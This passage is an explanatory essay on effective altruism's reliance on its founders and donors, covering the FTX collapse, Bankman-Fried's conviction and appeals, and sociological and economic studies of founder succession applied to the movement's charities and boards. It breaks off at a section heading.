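# Effective Altruism's Dependence on Its Founders and What the FTX Collapse Revealed

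## How effective altruism began, who founded it and what happened at FTX

Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible, and then act on the answer. Some give money to charities that can show results, and others choose their careers for the good they might do. Their main causes are global health and poverty, the welfare of farmed animals, and threats to humanity's survival. The movement is strongest in English-speaking countries, especially at elite universities and in the technology industry around San Francisco.

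Earning to give means taking a highly paid job in order to donate a large part of the salary. Supporters argue that a talented trader may do more good by funding several aid workers than by becoming one. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important moral priorities, because future people may vastly outnumber those alive now. AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including by escaping human control. Many people in the field have no tie to effective altruism, though the movement's donors funded much of the field's growth.

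### The founding organisations

The movement's intellectual source is the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" he argued that distance makes no moral difference. He reasoned that anyone who would muddy their clothes to pull a drowning child from a pond should also give up comforts to save a child on another continent. Singer did not set up any of the movement's central organisations. Their founders, some thirty-five years later, took up the practical question of where the money should go, which his argument leaves open.

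The earliest of these organisations came out of finance rather than philosophy. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were colleagues at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates when they tried to decide where to give their own money and found that charities could rarely tell them what a donation achieved. In 2007 they started GiveWell, which investigates charities and publishes a short list of those that save or improve lives most cheaply.

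The philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can at Oxford in November 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. William MacAskill, then a graduate student in philosophy, and Ord's wife, the doctor Bernadette Young, helped Ord set it up. In 2011 MacAskill and a student, Benjamin Todd, founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which jobs do the most good and is named for the rough number of working hours in a career. In its early years it was the main advocate of earning to give, which its staff later emphasized much less.

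In 2011 the two Oxford groups decided to form a single umbrella charity and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the movement its name. The charity was running by 2012. The names have since changed, which confuses newcomers. The umbrella charity became Effective Ventures (EV), and Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is now the name of the organisation that runs the movement's conferences, online forum and support for local groups.

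The largest donors were in California. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away most of their fortune. Tuna began working with GiveWell on research into larger and riskier kinds of giving. This work, first called GiveWell Labs, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, led by Karnofsky. When it separated from GiveWell in 2017, Hassenfeld stayed to run GiveWell. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

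The AI safety strand of effective altruism began before the movement had a name. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to start the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, and Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. By the late 2000s both were warning that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. Their readers overlapped with GiveWell's and Ord's, and over the next decade the communities partly merged. AI safety therefore had its own intellectual leaders, and it drew mainly money and recruits from effective altruism.

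### Ideas, organisations and money

The movement's founders, leaders and backers could each take away different things by leaving. People often obscure this difference by speaking of them as one group.

Ord and MacAskill made the moral case for giving more and giving better, and later for longtermism, in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Karnofsky and Hassenfeld mainly built organisations, hiring researchers, choosing methods and running offices that had to produce work every year. Moskovitz and Tuna are anchor donors, meaning donors whose withdrawal would force many organisations to shrink or close. Sam Bankman-Fried was also one in 2021 and 2022.

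These roles overlap. MacAskill built organisations as well as developing arguments, and sat on boards with the same few colleagues. Karnofsky moved from evaluating charities to advising on how an anchor donor's fortune should be spent, which gave him a good deal of influence over that money. The roles are still worth distinguishing because losing each does different damage. When an author falls silent, the books stay in print, but the movement may have nobody whom outsiders recognise as speaking for it. An organisation that loses its director can look for a new one. When a donor stops giving, every recipient without other income has to cut its spending by the time its cash runs out, however good its ideas or management.

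### How Bankman-Fried came in

Bankman-Fried, who founded none of these institutions, was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when MacAskill met him, around 2012. He cared about animal welfare and was considering working on it directly, but MacAskill suggested that he might do more good by earning to give. Bankman-Fried took the advice. He interned at the trading firm Jane Street in 2013, joined it full time after graduating in 2014, and gave about half his salary to charity.

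Bankman-Fried left Jane Street in September 2017 and was CEA's director of development from October to November. That November he started a trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay of CEA. Some of its early capital came from the investor Luke Ding and from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who also gives to effective altruist causes. People from effective altruism therefore helped to staff and finance his firm before he began funding the movement.

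Bankman-Fried opened the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and ranked as high as 41st on the Forbes list of the richest Americans. The FTX Foundation began in February 2021. The FTX Future Fund, which made grants for humanity's long-term future, followed in 2022, and MacAskill was one of its advisers.

It remains unclear how sincere Bankman-Fried was, though the answer made little practical difference to the organisations that depended on his grants. In November 2022, after FTX collapsed, he agreed in an exchange with the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He later said he had meant corporate displays of virtue, not malaria nets or pandemic prevention.

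### The collapse

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited dollars or cryptocurrency, traded, and expected to be able to withdraw their balance. Alameda was a separate firm that traded for its own profit, and by 2021 Bankman-Fried owned about 90 per cent of it. He committed fraud by letting Alameda use FTX customers' deposits while telling customers their money was safe.

Alameda gained access to FTX customers' deposits in two ways. Senior engineers testified that, at Bankman-Fried's direction, they had given Alameda a practically unlimited line of credit on the exchange and exempted it from posting collateral. Also, before FTX had its own bank account, customers deposited dollars by wiring them to accounts that Alameda controlled. Alameda spent the money on investments, loan repayments, property and political donations. The resulting debt grew to about $8 billion and did not appear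 in Alameda's main account on the exchange.

An arrangement like this can last as long as most customers don't withdraw their money. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's holdings consisted largely of FTT, a token issued by FTX, so much of the firm's apparent wealth depended on confidence in FTX. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its large holding of FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, as in a bank run, and FTX could not pay them. Binance tentatively agreed to buy FTX on 8 November and backed out the next day. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than 130 related companies filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried resigned. The Future Fund's staff resigned together that same week. Bankman-Fried's replacement, John J. Ray III, had led the recovery of assets for creditors of the energy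 company Enron. Ray told the bankruptcy court that he had never in his career seen such a complete failure of corporate controls.

### The criminal case and where it stands

Police in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December 2022. At his trial in New York in October 2023, Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, and the FTX executives Gary Wang and Nishad Singh testified against him under plea deals. His lawyers said he was an overworked and inexperienced entrepreneur who had made mistakes but had not meant to steal. Bankman-Fried testified that he had confirmed only in the autumn of 2022 that Alameda was spending the dollar deposits. Former colleagues conceded that he might not have known exactly how the companies processed that money, but said that he alone was in charge of both.

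On 2 November 2023 the jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts, two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). He refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for the chance that some of them would get money back.

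Several of FTX's investments rose in value after the bankruptcy, above all a $500 million stake in the AI company Anthropic. Molly White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* explains that the proceeds helped substantially to repay customers. These gains became central to Bankman-Fried's appeal. He argued that FTX had been solvent throughout, and that Kaplan had wrongly stopped him from showing the jury that his investments were sound.

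On 12 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and forfeiture. It followed a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Kousisis v. United States*, under which a person commits fraud by using a material lie to obtain someone's money, even without intending to leave the victim poorer. The judges held that the fraud on FTX's customers was complete as soon as their money went to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). The later recovery of the assets therefore does not affect his guilt.

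Bankman-Fried also wrote his own motion for a new trial, citing what he said was new evidence, then asked to withdraw it because he did not expect Kaplan to be fair. Kaplan refused the withdrawal and denied the motion on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). In the week of the appeal ruling, Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon. White found it odd that he had requested the kind granted after a sentence is completed, which could restore rights such as voting but would not release him early.

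Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court, the last step in the courts, in September 2026. He asked the justices to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. White had already judged that the Court was unlikely to hear the case. The Court appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December 2026, so the conviction and the 25-year sentence stand.

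### What the collapse put to the test

In under ten days, effective altruism lost Sam Bankman-Fried as one of its main donors, and William MacAskill, who had steered him towards finance, had to answer for him in public. Moskovitz and Tuna still had their fortune. Hassenfeld was still running GiveWell, which was older than the movement's name and had grown up around a different set of people. The FTX collapse is therefore a fairly direct test of what happens when a donor disappears. It is a much less direct test of what happens when founders leave, since none of them left that week, and those who later stepped back did so gradually and for more than one reason. Working out which parts of effective altruism depended on which founders, and which carried on without them, also requires looking at who held which offices and what their successors managed to keep going.

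## What theory and studies of other organisations say happens when founders go

Sociologists have argued for more than a century about what happens to an organisation when its founder leaves, and economists have more recently measured the effects in companies and research fields. There seems to be no comparable study of a large sample of social movements, so any judgement of effective altruism's prospects has to rest on theory and on organisations that only partly resemble it. The theories disagree about what an organisation loses when its founder leaves, and about whether a smooth succession makes it any easier for members to control.

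### How personal authority passes to successors

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), distinguished three grounds on which people accept someone's right to command. They may obey because a rule gives that person an office, as taxpayers obey a tax inspector, or because custom has always put a certain family or elder in charge. They may also obey a particular person, such as a prophet or war leader, because they believe that person is exceptional. Weber called this charismatic authority, and by his definition it depends on the followers' belief, whether or not the leader has unusual gifts.

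Weber concluded that a charismatic leader picks helpers for their devotion, so the helpers have no career ladder, fixed duties or regular salary, and the group lives largely on gifts. The leader also has to keep succeeding. If the leader fails for long enough, and above all if the followers stop benefiting, they stop believing and the leader loses authority without being dismissed.

Weber thought that when the leader of such a group dies or leaves, followers usually want the community to go on, and the leader's staff want it even more, because their income and standing depend on it. They therefore turn the leader's personal authority into offices, rules and an agreed way of choosing successors, a process Weber called routinisation. The reference entry *Charisma, Routinization of* quotes him as writing that charismatic relationships, if they last at all, become "either traditionalized or rationalized,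 or a combination of both". On the traditional path, followers believe that an heir inherits the leader's gift, while on the rational-legal path they obey whoever fills the office under the rules.

Weber listed six ways of finding a successor. Followers can search for someone who has the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists search for a new Dalai Lama. They can consult an oracle or draw lots. The leader can name an heir, or the leader's staff can name one whom the community then accepts. The authority can pass to the leader's family. A ritual can also attach it to an office, as ordination does for a priest, whose sacraments are valid regardless of his personal qualities.

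Weber's theory of charismatic authority needs some adjustment to fit effective altruism, because the movement's founders never commanded obedience from most supporters and gained much of their influence through arguments that readers could check. Still, people who lack the time to check tend to defer, and a newcomer who picks a career because MacAskill recommends it is relying partly on his personal authority. Weber's distinction between personal authority and the authority of an office also explains why a board can replace GiveWell's director but nobody can appoint a successor to MacAskill's position in the movement.

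Effective altruism's founders are still alive. Routinisation can happen during a founder's lifetime, and it probably goes better when the founder helps. But a new director has a harder time establishing authority if staff and donors can still call the old one. On Weber's account, a founder can also lose authority without leaving, through a conspicuous failure such as having vouched for Bankman-Fried.

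### Rule by a few, with formal offices and without them

Robert Michels, a sociologist who had belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, argued that creating offices may solve the problem of succession but leave members with less say than before. The party was the largest socialist party in the world and was committed to democracy, so he reasoned that if a small group came to rule even there, it would happen nearly anywhere.

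In *Oligarchy*, a selection from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Michels argues that members appoint delegates because thousands of people cannot meet to settle every question. The delegates, he says, become full-time officials and learn more about law, finance and negotiation than ordinary members, who then struggle to check their work. The officials also run the party's newspapers and control its funds. Most members attend few meetings and feel grateful to those who do the work, so they re-elect the same people until a temporary post becomes something like a possession. When members do object, a leader can offer to resign, and the members usually back down for fear of losing someone they cannot replace.

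Michels also argued that officials who earn their living from the party have a strong interest in its survival, so they grow cautious about anything that might endanger it. In time they treat the organisation as an end in itself rather than a means. He summed up his argument as "Who says organization says oligarchy", and called it an iron law.

Few scholars now accept the iron law of oligarchy as a law without exceptions. *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (Jacobin, 2024) criticises Michels but accepts that professional functionaries at least tend to dominate large parties. The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, which organised American printers. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, found that two organised parties competed for the union's leadership and regularly replaced each other in office.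 The book attributed this partly to the printers' unusual circumstances. They earned good wages, spent much of their leisure together, and could return to the trade without much loss after holding office.

Michels's argument applies to effective altruism, with one large difference. The Social Democrats' voting members lost control of the party to its officials, whereas effective altruism never had voting members. Its organisations are mostly charities, whose trustees usually choose new trustees, so a change of directors may be very weak evidence of whether power has spread. Michels would expect the founders' successors to resemble them and to have risen through the same circle.

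The feminist and political scientist Jo Freeman argued that groups can't avoid these problems by having no officers, as the women's liberation movement had tried to do. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s that Jacobin reprinted in 2019, she wrote that any group that meets for long enough develops a structure. If nobody writes the structure down, only insiders know how decisions get made. These insiders are typically friends who are also active in the same cause. They talk outside meetings, consult each other first, and often don't realise they are an elite. Other members have no known way to join them, and can't vote them out because nobody elected them.

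Freeman extended the argument to publicity. Reporters want someone to quote, so if a movement refuses to choose spokeswomen, the press will choose them instead. She called this the star system. The women whom reporters picked had not asked the movement for the role, but other members often resented and attacked them for it. A woman who had been attacked enough might leave and no longer feel any duty to the movement, while the press might go on treating her as its voice. The movement could not take the role away from her because it had never given it to her.

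Freeman's remedy was to make the structure open. A group should delegate specific tasks to specific people by a known procedure and hold them accountable for the results. It should also spread authority among many members, rotate posts, and share information and resources widely. The foreword to a 1984 pamphlet edition of her essay reports that some activists thought this would begin a better period, while others, such as Cathy Levine, feared a return to stifling bureaucracy. Michels would have objected that elected officers can also become an elite. Freeman's claim is more modest than his and easier to defend, since she expected rules to make leaders removable, not to make everyone equal.

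The groups she wrote about were small and run by volunteers, while effective altruism has registered charities with boards, accounts and paid staff. Her essay applies better to the friendships, shared houses, invitations and private conversations that connect the charities, and through which people in a close community decide whom to trust. It also applies to how people become the movement's public faces. Supporters have no procedure for choosing who represents them, so journalists and publishers have done much of the choosing.

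### The power of whoever supplies the money

These arguments concern leaders and followers, but an organisation can also depend on someone who holds no post in it. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, argued that managers' choices depend heavily on what they need from outsiders and on who can withhold it. This is called resource dependence, and it gives an organisation's funders power over it.

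Pfeffer and Salancik treated the strength of the dependence as the product of two factors. The first is the resource's importance, meaning its share of the organisation's inputs and whether the organisation could carry on without it. The second is how far a few suppliers control the resource, which depends on how freely they can decide who gets it and whether there are other sources. Because the factors multiply, a low value of either can cancel the dependence. A charity that needs donations to survive may still be independent if ten thousand people supply them. It may also buy all its stationery from one shop without depending on the shop, because stationery matters little to its survival.

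Managers try to reduce the dependence or adapt to it. They look for other suppliers, build reserves, invite the supplier onto the board, or do what the supplier wants, often before being asked. A funder can therefore shape an organisation without giving instructions, so the absence of any record of interference does not show that the funder lacks influence.

The book's two case studies, on Israeli managers and American defence contractors, concern businesses that dealt with a government. A private donor has more discretion than a government buyer because it has no legislature or tendering rules to satisfy. Researchers have also cited the theory far more often than they have tested it. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, addressed the concern, which they traced to Pfeffer's own introduction to a later edition, that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor.

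On this theory, founders may matter less to effective altruism than they seem to, because a grantee can keep its income after a famous founder leaves, or lose it while the founder stays. But where a founder personally holds the donor's trust, depending on the donor also means depending on the founder. Losing Karnofsky's advice could have threatened the income of Moskovitz and Tuna's grantees more than losing an essayist would have.

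### Firms and research fields after a death

A founder's contribution is hard to measure because founders often leave when their organisation is already doing badly or has just done very well. Several economists have avoided this problem by studying deaths, whose timing usually has little to do with an organisation's performance.

Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied how entrepreneurs' deaths affected Norwegian companies in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022). According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, they used tax records on 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015. They defined an entrepreneur as anyone who owned at least a tenth of a firm at the start, and found about 1,500 who died. They then compared each firm's accounts before and after the death with those of firms whose entrepreneurs lived. The main effect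 on small firms was that many closed, while sales at larger firms fell by about 60 per cent on average.

Becker and Hvide's *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), an earlier version of the study, uses a stricter definition of an entrepreneur, an owner of more than half the shares, which left 16,127 firms and 205 deaths. Becker and Hvide matched each affected firm with a similar one founded in the same year and compared how the two changed. An owner's death cut a firm's survival by about 25 per cent and doubled its chance of bankruptcy. They had expected a dip followed by a recovery, but after four or five years the affected firms showed no sign of catching up.

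To check whether any sudden change at the top would be as disruptive, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firm with the deaths of those the firm had hired. The deaths of founders did much more harm. The published study also found a smaller effect when the dead owner had only invested money and did not work in the firm.

Evidence from the United States is similar. In *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* (NBER, 2021), Joonkyu Choi, Nathan Goldschlag, John Haltiwanger and J. Daniel Kim found large and lasting losses in survival, growth and productivity after the death of a founder or of an employee who had joined in the firm's first year. So some of what looks like a founder's special contribution may come from the whole early team.

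Effective altruism's organisations differ from these firms, and most of the differences suggest a smaller loss when a founder leaves. The Norwegian firms were mostly tiny, and the 2015 version of the study found a weaker effect in firms more than seven years old and no detectable effect in the largest fifth. The later study, which covered far more deaths, still found a serious setback among firms over eight years old, so age offers only partial protection. The deaths were also abrupt, whereas a founder who plans to leave can train a successor and answer questions afterwards.

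Two differences point the other way. Unlike a dead founder, a living one can embarrass the organisation by being caught up in a scandal years after handing over. The finding about owners who only supplied money should also not reassure anyone who depends on a donor. A shareholder's capital stays in the company after the shareholder dies, but a charity funded by annual grants has to win the money again each year.

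Ideas may fare differently from companies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to life-science fields after a leading scientist died. They identified 12,935 elite scientists by funding, citations, patents, prizes and academy membership. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. Using an algorithm that compares the keywords, titles and abstracts of papers, they identified 3,076 narrow subfields around the dead scientists' recent work and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

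After a star's death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison group would suggest. Other scientists published 8.6 per cent more, and within five years their growing output had made up for the whole loss. The number of their papers among the most cited one per cent of all papers rose by about 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited ones did not rise. Most of the scientists behind the increase had previously worked in other fields, and they drew on newer research and cited the star's circle less.

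Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They doubted that the stars had actively kept outsiders out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel awarding federal research grants, and only three had edited journals. The influx was larger where the dead scientist had been more eminent. It was smaller, though often not by a statistically significant margin, where the star's collaborators formed a close group or controlled funding. There was no detectable influx where relatively many collaborators sat on the grant panels.

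If a movement's thinking behaves like a scientific field, losing a founder could improve it, though the founder's close colleagues would suffer. Companies seem to react in the opposite way. Startups that lost a founder were about 50 per cent less likely to change than near-identical firms that kept theirs, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What happens to a business when the founder leaves*. This may be because outsiders can enter a research field without permission, while a company that loses its founder has only its own staff to rethink what it does, and they may not feel entitled to. Effective altruism has both a literature that anyone can contribute to and organisations that only a board or a director can redirect.

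The comparison is looser for living founders, because the stars in the study had died. A philosopher who gives up his board seats is still the person newcomers read first, and if his presence was what deterred rivals, resigning would not remove the deterrent. The National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research funder, kept awarding grants in these fields, and outsiders won more of them after a star died. In a movement with one or two main grantmakers, outsiders may instead be in the position of the scientists who faced a panel of the star's old colleagues. Azoulay and colleagues advised against applying their results even to sciences organised differently from biomedicine.

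### Nonprofits whose founders stepped down

The evidence about charities is closer to effective altruism's circumstances, but much weaker. Stewart (2016) found only a few empirical studies of nonprofits changing directors, all case studies or small samples, and also interviewed the new executives of forty organisations.

The most useful numbers come from the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits. In *Making Founder Successions Work*, Tuomala, Yeh and Milway (2018) randomly sampled 2,000 American nonprofits with revenue above $3 million and found 106 whose founder had stepped down as head between 2009 and 2015. They also surveyed board members and nonprofit leaders, who described 202 such transitions, and interviewed 49 people at 31 organisations. In the survey, 24 per cent of founders had been forced out, 31 per cent had left amicably for good, and 45 per cent had stayed in some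 role, such as board member, adviser or employee.

Tuomala and colleagues concluded that the best arrangement pairs a successor from inside the organisation with a founder who stays on in a different job. They also concluded that the usual advice to boards, to make a clean break with the founder, is often wrong.

| Outcome | Founder stayed, successor from inside | All other founder transitions |
|---|---|---|
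| Revenue grew faster than control group | 47% | 39% |
| Successor stayed more than three years | 73% | 65% |
| Organisation reported a successful transition | 88% | 69% |

These gaps are less impressive than they look. The right-hand column includes the founders whom boards forced out, and those transitions would probably have gone badly under any arrangement. Founders also tend to stay where relations are good, so good relations may explain both the staying and the success. The widest gap is in self-reported data. The eight-point difference in revenue could easily be chance, because its standard error would be nearly ten points even if the 106 transitions had divided equally between the two groups. Tuomala and colleagues published no significance tests and did not describe how they built the control group.

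Former founders helped most when they kept to one limited task, especially raising money. Of the respondents, 58 per cent thought that a founder who mentored the successor from a board seat had done so effectively, compared with 80 per cent where the founder stayed on the staff. Wendy Kopp, who founded the teaching charity Teach For America, became its chair when she stopped running it. She later thought this was a mistake, because it made her the boss of her successors and she risked looking like an overbearing founder whenever she asserted herself.

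Tuomala and colleagues also found common weaknesses in boards that had developed under a founder. These boards rarely reviewed the founder's performance, monitored finances loosely, and were not independent enough of the founder. The organisations with the best transitions had fixed these problems beforehand.

Unlike the studies of deaths, this one concerns founders who are alive and often still around, as effective altruism's are. But it treats each nonprofit as separate. A founder who advises the charity he used to run can overshadow his successor. If he is also friends with other charities' directors, or advises their main funder, he can overshadow several leaders at once, and no single board can set the limits of his role.

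### Alcoholics Anonymous and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference

Two twentieth-century movements show what handing over authority can involve. Each had a famous founder, and they went very different ways afterwards.

Bill Wilson and Bob Smith started Alcoholics Anonymous in 1935. Smith died in November 1950. The following spring, elected delegates from across the United States and Canada met as the first General Service Conference, initially as a trial. At a convention in St Louis in 1955, Wilson handed the conference the leadership that he and Smith had exercised.

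Bill Wilson, the co-founder of Alcoholics Anonymous, lived until 1971 and kept trying to influence its elected conference. For about ten years he argued that alcoholics should form a majority of the trustees, who were then mostly sympathetic outsiders. The conference did not agree until 1966, which shows that it had real authority. Its delegates serve short terms, and a candidate normally needs two-thirds of the votes. If several ballots fail to produce that, the meeting draws lots, one of the methods Weber listed for choosing a charismatic leader's successor.

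Its rules on money and fame were as important. Groups and the central office take donations only from members, and the central office limits each member's gifts to a few thousand dollars a year. In the late 1930s Wilson had hoped for a large gift from John D. Rockefeller Jr., who gave a small one because he thought money would spoil the fellowship. Members also stay anonymous in the press. Wilson turned down an honorary degree from Yale for this reason in 1954, giving up some of the standing that Freeman would later warn about. By the organisation's own estimates, membership grew from around 300,000 at Wilson's death to roughly two million.

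The Southern Christian Leadership Conference depended much more on one man, Martin Luther King Jr. Black ministers founded it in 1957 to coordinate protests against segregation, with King as president. It was a coalition of churches and local groups and had no mass membership of its own. King settled quarrels among his strong-willed lieutenants, and his speeches brought in much of the money.

After Martin Luther King was assassinated on 4 April 1968, Ralph Abernathy, his closest colleague and chosen successor, immediately took over the Southern Christian Leadership Conference. Abernathy went ahead with the campaign against poverty that King had been planning, and protesters camped in Washington for about six weeks until the police cleared them out. But he could not hold King's lieutenants together. Jesse Jackson left in 1971 to set up his own organisation in Chicago and took many staff and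 supporters with him. King's widow, Coretta Scott King, was building a memorial centre that appealed to many of the same donors. The Conference's income and staff shrank, and Joseph Lowery replaced Abernathy in 1977. It still exists but never recovered its influence.

King's death does not explain the whole decline. Congress had passed the main civil rights laws in 1964 and 1965, so the movement had already achieved many of the goals that had united it. King had also lost allies and donations before he died because he opposed the Vietnam War. The two cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they are not a sound basis for estimating the odds of success.

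These cases do allow a comparison of mechanisms. Abernathy had King's blessing and the title, but these did not bring him the loyalty that people had felt towards King. Wilson gave his authority to a procedure sixteen years before he died, which left time for members to get used to overruling him. Effective altruism's founders are alive and could still do the same.

Alcoholics Anonymous's rules on donations would be harder for effective altruism to copy. An Alcoholics Anonymous meeting needs little more than a room and some coffee, but a movement that buys malaria nets and pays research salaries would have to become much smaller to run on small gifts from members. Effective altruism is closer to King's organisation in its reliance on outside money and well-known speakers. MacAskill has also compared effective altruism with other movements, chiefly on how centralised they are.

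### Four tests of outlasting the founders

A movement can survive in name but fail in most of the ways its supporters care about, so it helps to define in advance what outlasting its founders would mean. The theories and cases suggest four tests.

The first is whether the organisations run well under new leaders. Signs of this are that successors last more than a few years, that the work continues at a similar or higher standard, and that the new leaders can drop one of the founder's projects. Survival alone isn't enough, because Michels expected officials to keep an organisation alive after it had stopped serving its purpose.

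The second test is whether supporters stay. Total numbers can mislead, because new arrivals hide departures. A better measure is how many people who were active before the founders left, or before a scandal, are still active some years later. It also matters whether those who leave are the experienced ones.

A third test is whether the work would survive the loss of any one donor. Suppose a charity has enough cash to cover R months of its spending, and one donor provides a share s of its income. If that donor stops giving and the charity keeps spending as before, its cash lasts R ÷ s months. With a year's reserve, the charity has fifteen months if the donor supplied 80 per cent of its income, and five years if the donor supplied 20 per cent. This assumes that no other donor steps in, which is most realistic when many charities lose the same donor at once and all look for a replacement.

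The last test is whether members can investigate and correct their leaders. This requires that someone outside the leaders' circle can start an inquiry, see the relevant records, publish the findings and, if necessary, have a leader removed. A movement may pass the other three tests without meeting any of these conditions.

| Test | Weber | Michels | Freeman | Pfeffer and Salancik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
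| Organisations run well under new leaders | Yes, where the founder held an office that others can fill | They survive, but officials may put survival before the original aims | Badly, where the work ran through the founder's friendships | Yes, if the funding continues |
| Supporters stay | Those loyal to the person leave unless they transfer their loyalty to the institution | Most stay and take little part | Outsiders drift away when they find no way in | Paid staff follow the money |
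| Work survives the loss of any one donor | Only if regular income has replaced personal gifts | Officials search for new income and may bend the aims to get it | Doubtful, if only a few insiders know the donors | No, if the donor's share is large and others can't replace it |
| Members can correct leaders | Only if rules bind the office-holder | No, or not for long | Only if members appoint leaders openly and can remove them | Only as far as the main donor allows |

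These are applications of theories that were not written with such a movement in mind. Weber said little about accountability, and Freeman said little about large donors. Some cells would also be hard to disprove. For example, if a donor leaves and an organisation finds another, defenders of Pfeffer and Salancik can say the dependence was weaker than it looked, unless somebody had estimated it beforehand from the funding records.

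The theories give clearly different answers in a few situations. If able new directors take over and their organisations still close when a donor withdraws, resource dependence explains it better than Weber's theory of charisma. If funding holds steady and people leave because they no longer trust a founder, Weber's theory fits better. Michels and Freeman's disagreement over whether formal rules can make leaders answerable is the hardest to settle. It would take a case in which members successfully used the rules against a leader who had the standing and allies to resist. Elections and written policies alone would not be enough, because Michels's Social Democrats had both.

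## Boards and offices: how few people ran the institutions before 2022

When FTX collapsed, seven people held all eight trustee seats at the two charities that housed most of effective altruism's own organisations. This is easy to check because charities in Britain and the United States must publish their trustees' names. Freeman wanted groups to say publicly who holds which job, and the movement's charities did at least that. Outsiders can learn much less from the filings about how the trustees made decisions or who outside the boards influenced them.

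### How Effective Ventures worked

Effective Ventures (EV) consisted of two charities, EV UK in England and EV US in the United States. EV UK's legal name was Centre for Effective Altruism until 17 August 2022. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) describes eleven projects, including the one still called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. The others included EA Funds, which makes grants to small projects; Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors; and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that had left Oxford University in late 2021.

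EV was a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status, bank accounts and administration to projects that are not charities. A donor who wanted to support 80,000 Hours paid EV UK or EV US, which could spend the money only on that project. The director of 80,000 Hours set its strategy and ran its staff, while EV employed the staff, signed the contracts, kept the accounts and answered to the regulators. Most of the larger projects belonged to both charities, so they could hire people and collect tax-deductible gifts in either country. A new project could start work without first registering its own charity.

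The drawback was that 80,000 Hours, CEA and the others were not legally separate. If one of them provoked a lawsuit or took money from a fraudster, any claim would be against the charity that housed them all.

The project directors answered only to the trustees, who were volunteers and mostly busy with other jobs. In a charity of EV's size, trustees normally hire a chief executive and check that person's work. EV UK had no chief executive until 16 November 2022, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, when the board appointed Howie Lempel. EV US appointed one in January 2023. Before these appointments, decisions that affected several projects went to the boards, so the trustees were making executive decisions that they were also responsible for checking. EV's first in-house lawyer started in July 2022 and covered the British side, and EV US had no full-time equivalent.

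This might have been adequate for a small charity, but EV was growing fast. The two charities' combined spending rose from £23.7 million in the year to June 2021 to £79.2 million the next year, and the donations and grants they received rose from £39.7 million to about £112 million. (The published total for the second year is £140 million, but that includes £27.8 million of EV US's existing assets, which EV UK recorded as a gift when it took control in July 2021.) EV UK had 29 employees in 2021, 49 in 2022 and 102 in 2023, according to the *Effective Ventures Foundation* entry on the data site OpenCharities. In April 2022 it bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, to hold conferences.

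The trustees seem to have noticed the problem late. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2021), which MacAskill signed in March 2022, listed bad publicity, computer security, data breaches and complaints about equality and diversity as the key risks. Weak governance was added only in the next year's list, which the trustees completed after the collapse. By then they could point to the new lawyer and to a review of the board's make-up that they had scheduled for the last quarter of 2022, the same quarter in which FTX failed.

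### The people and their posts

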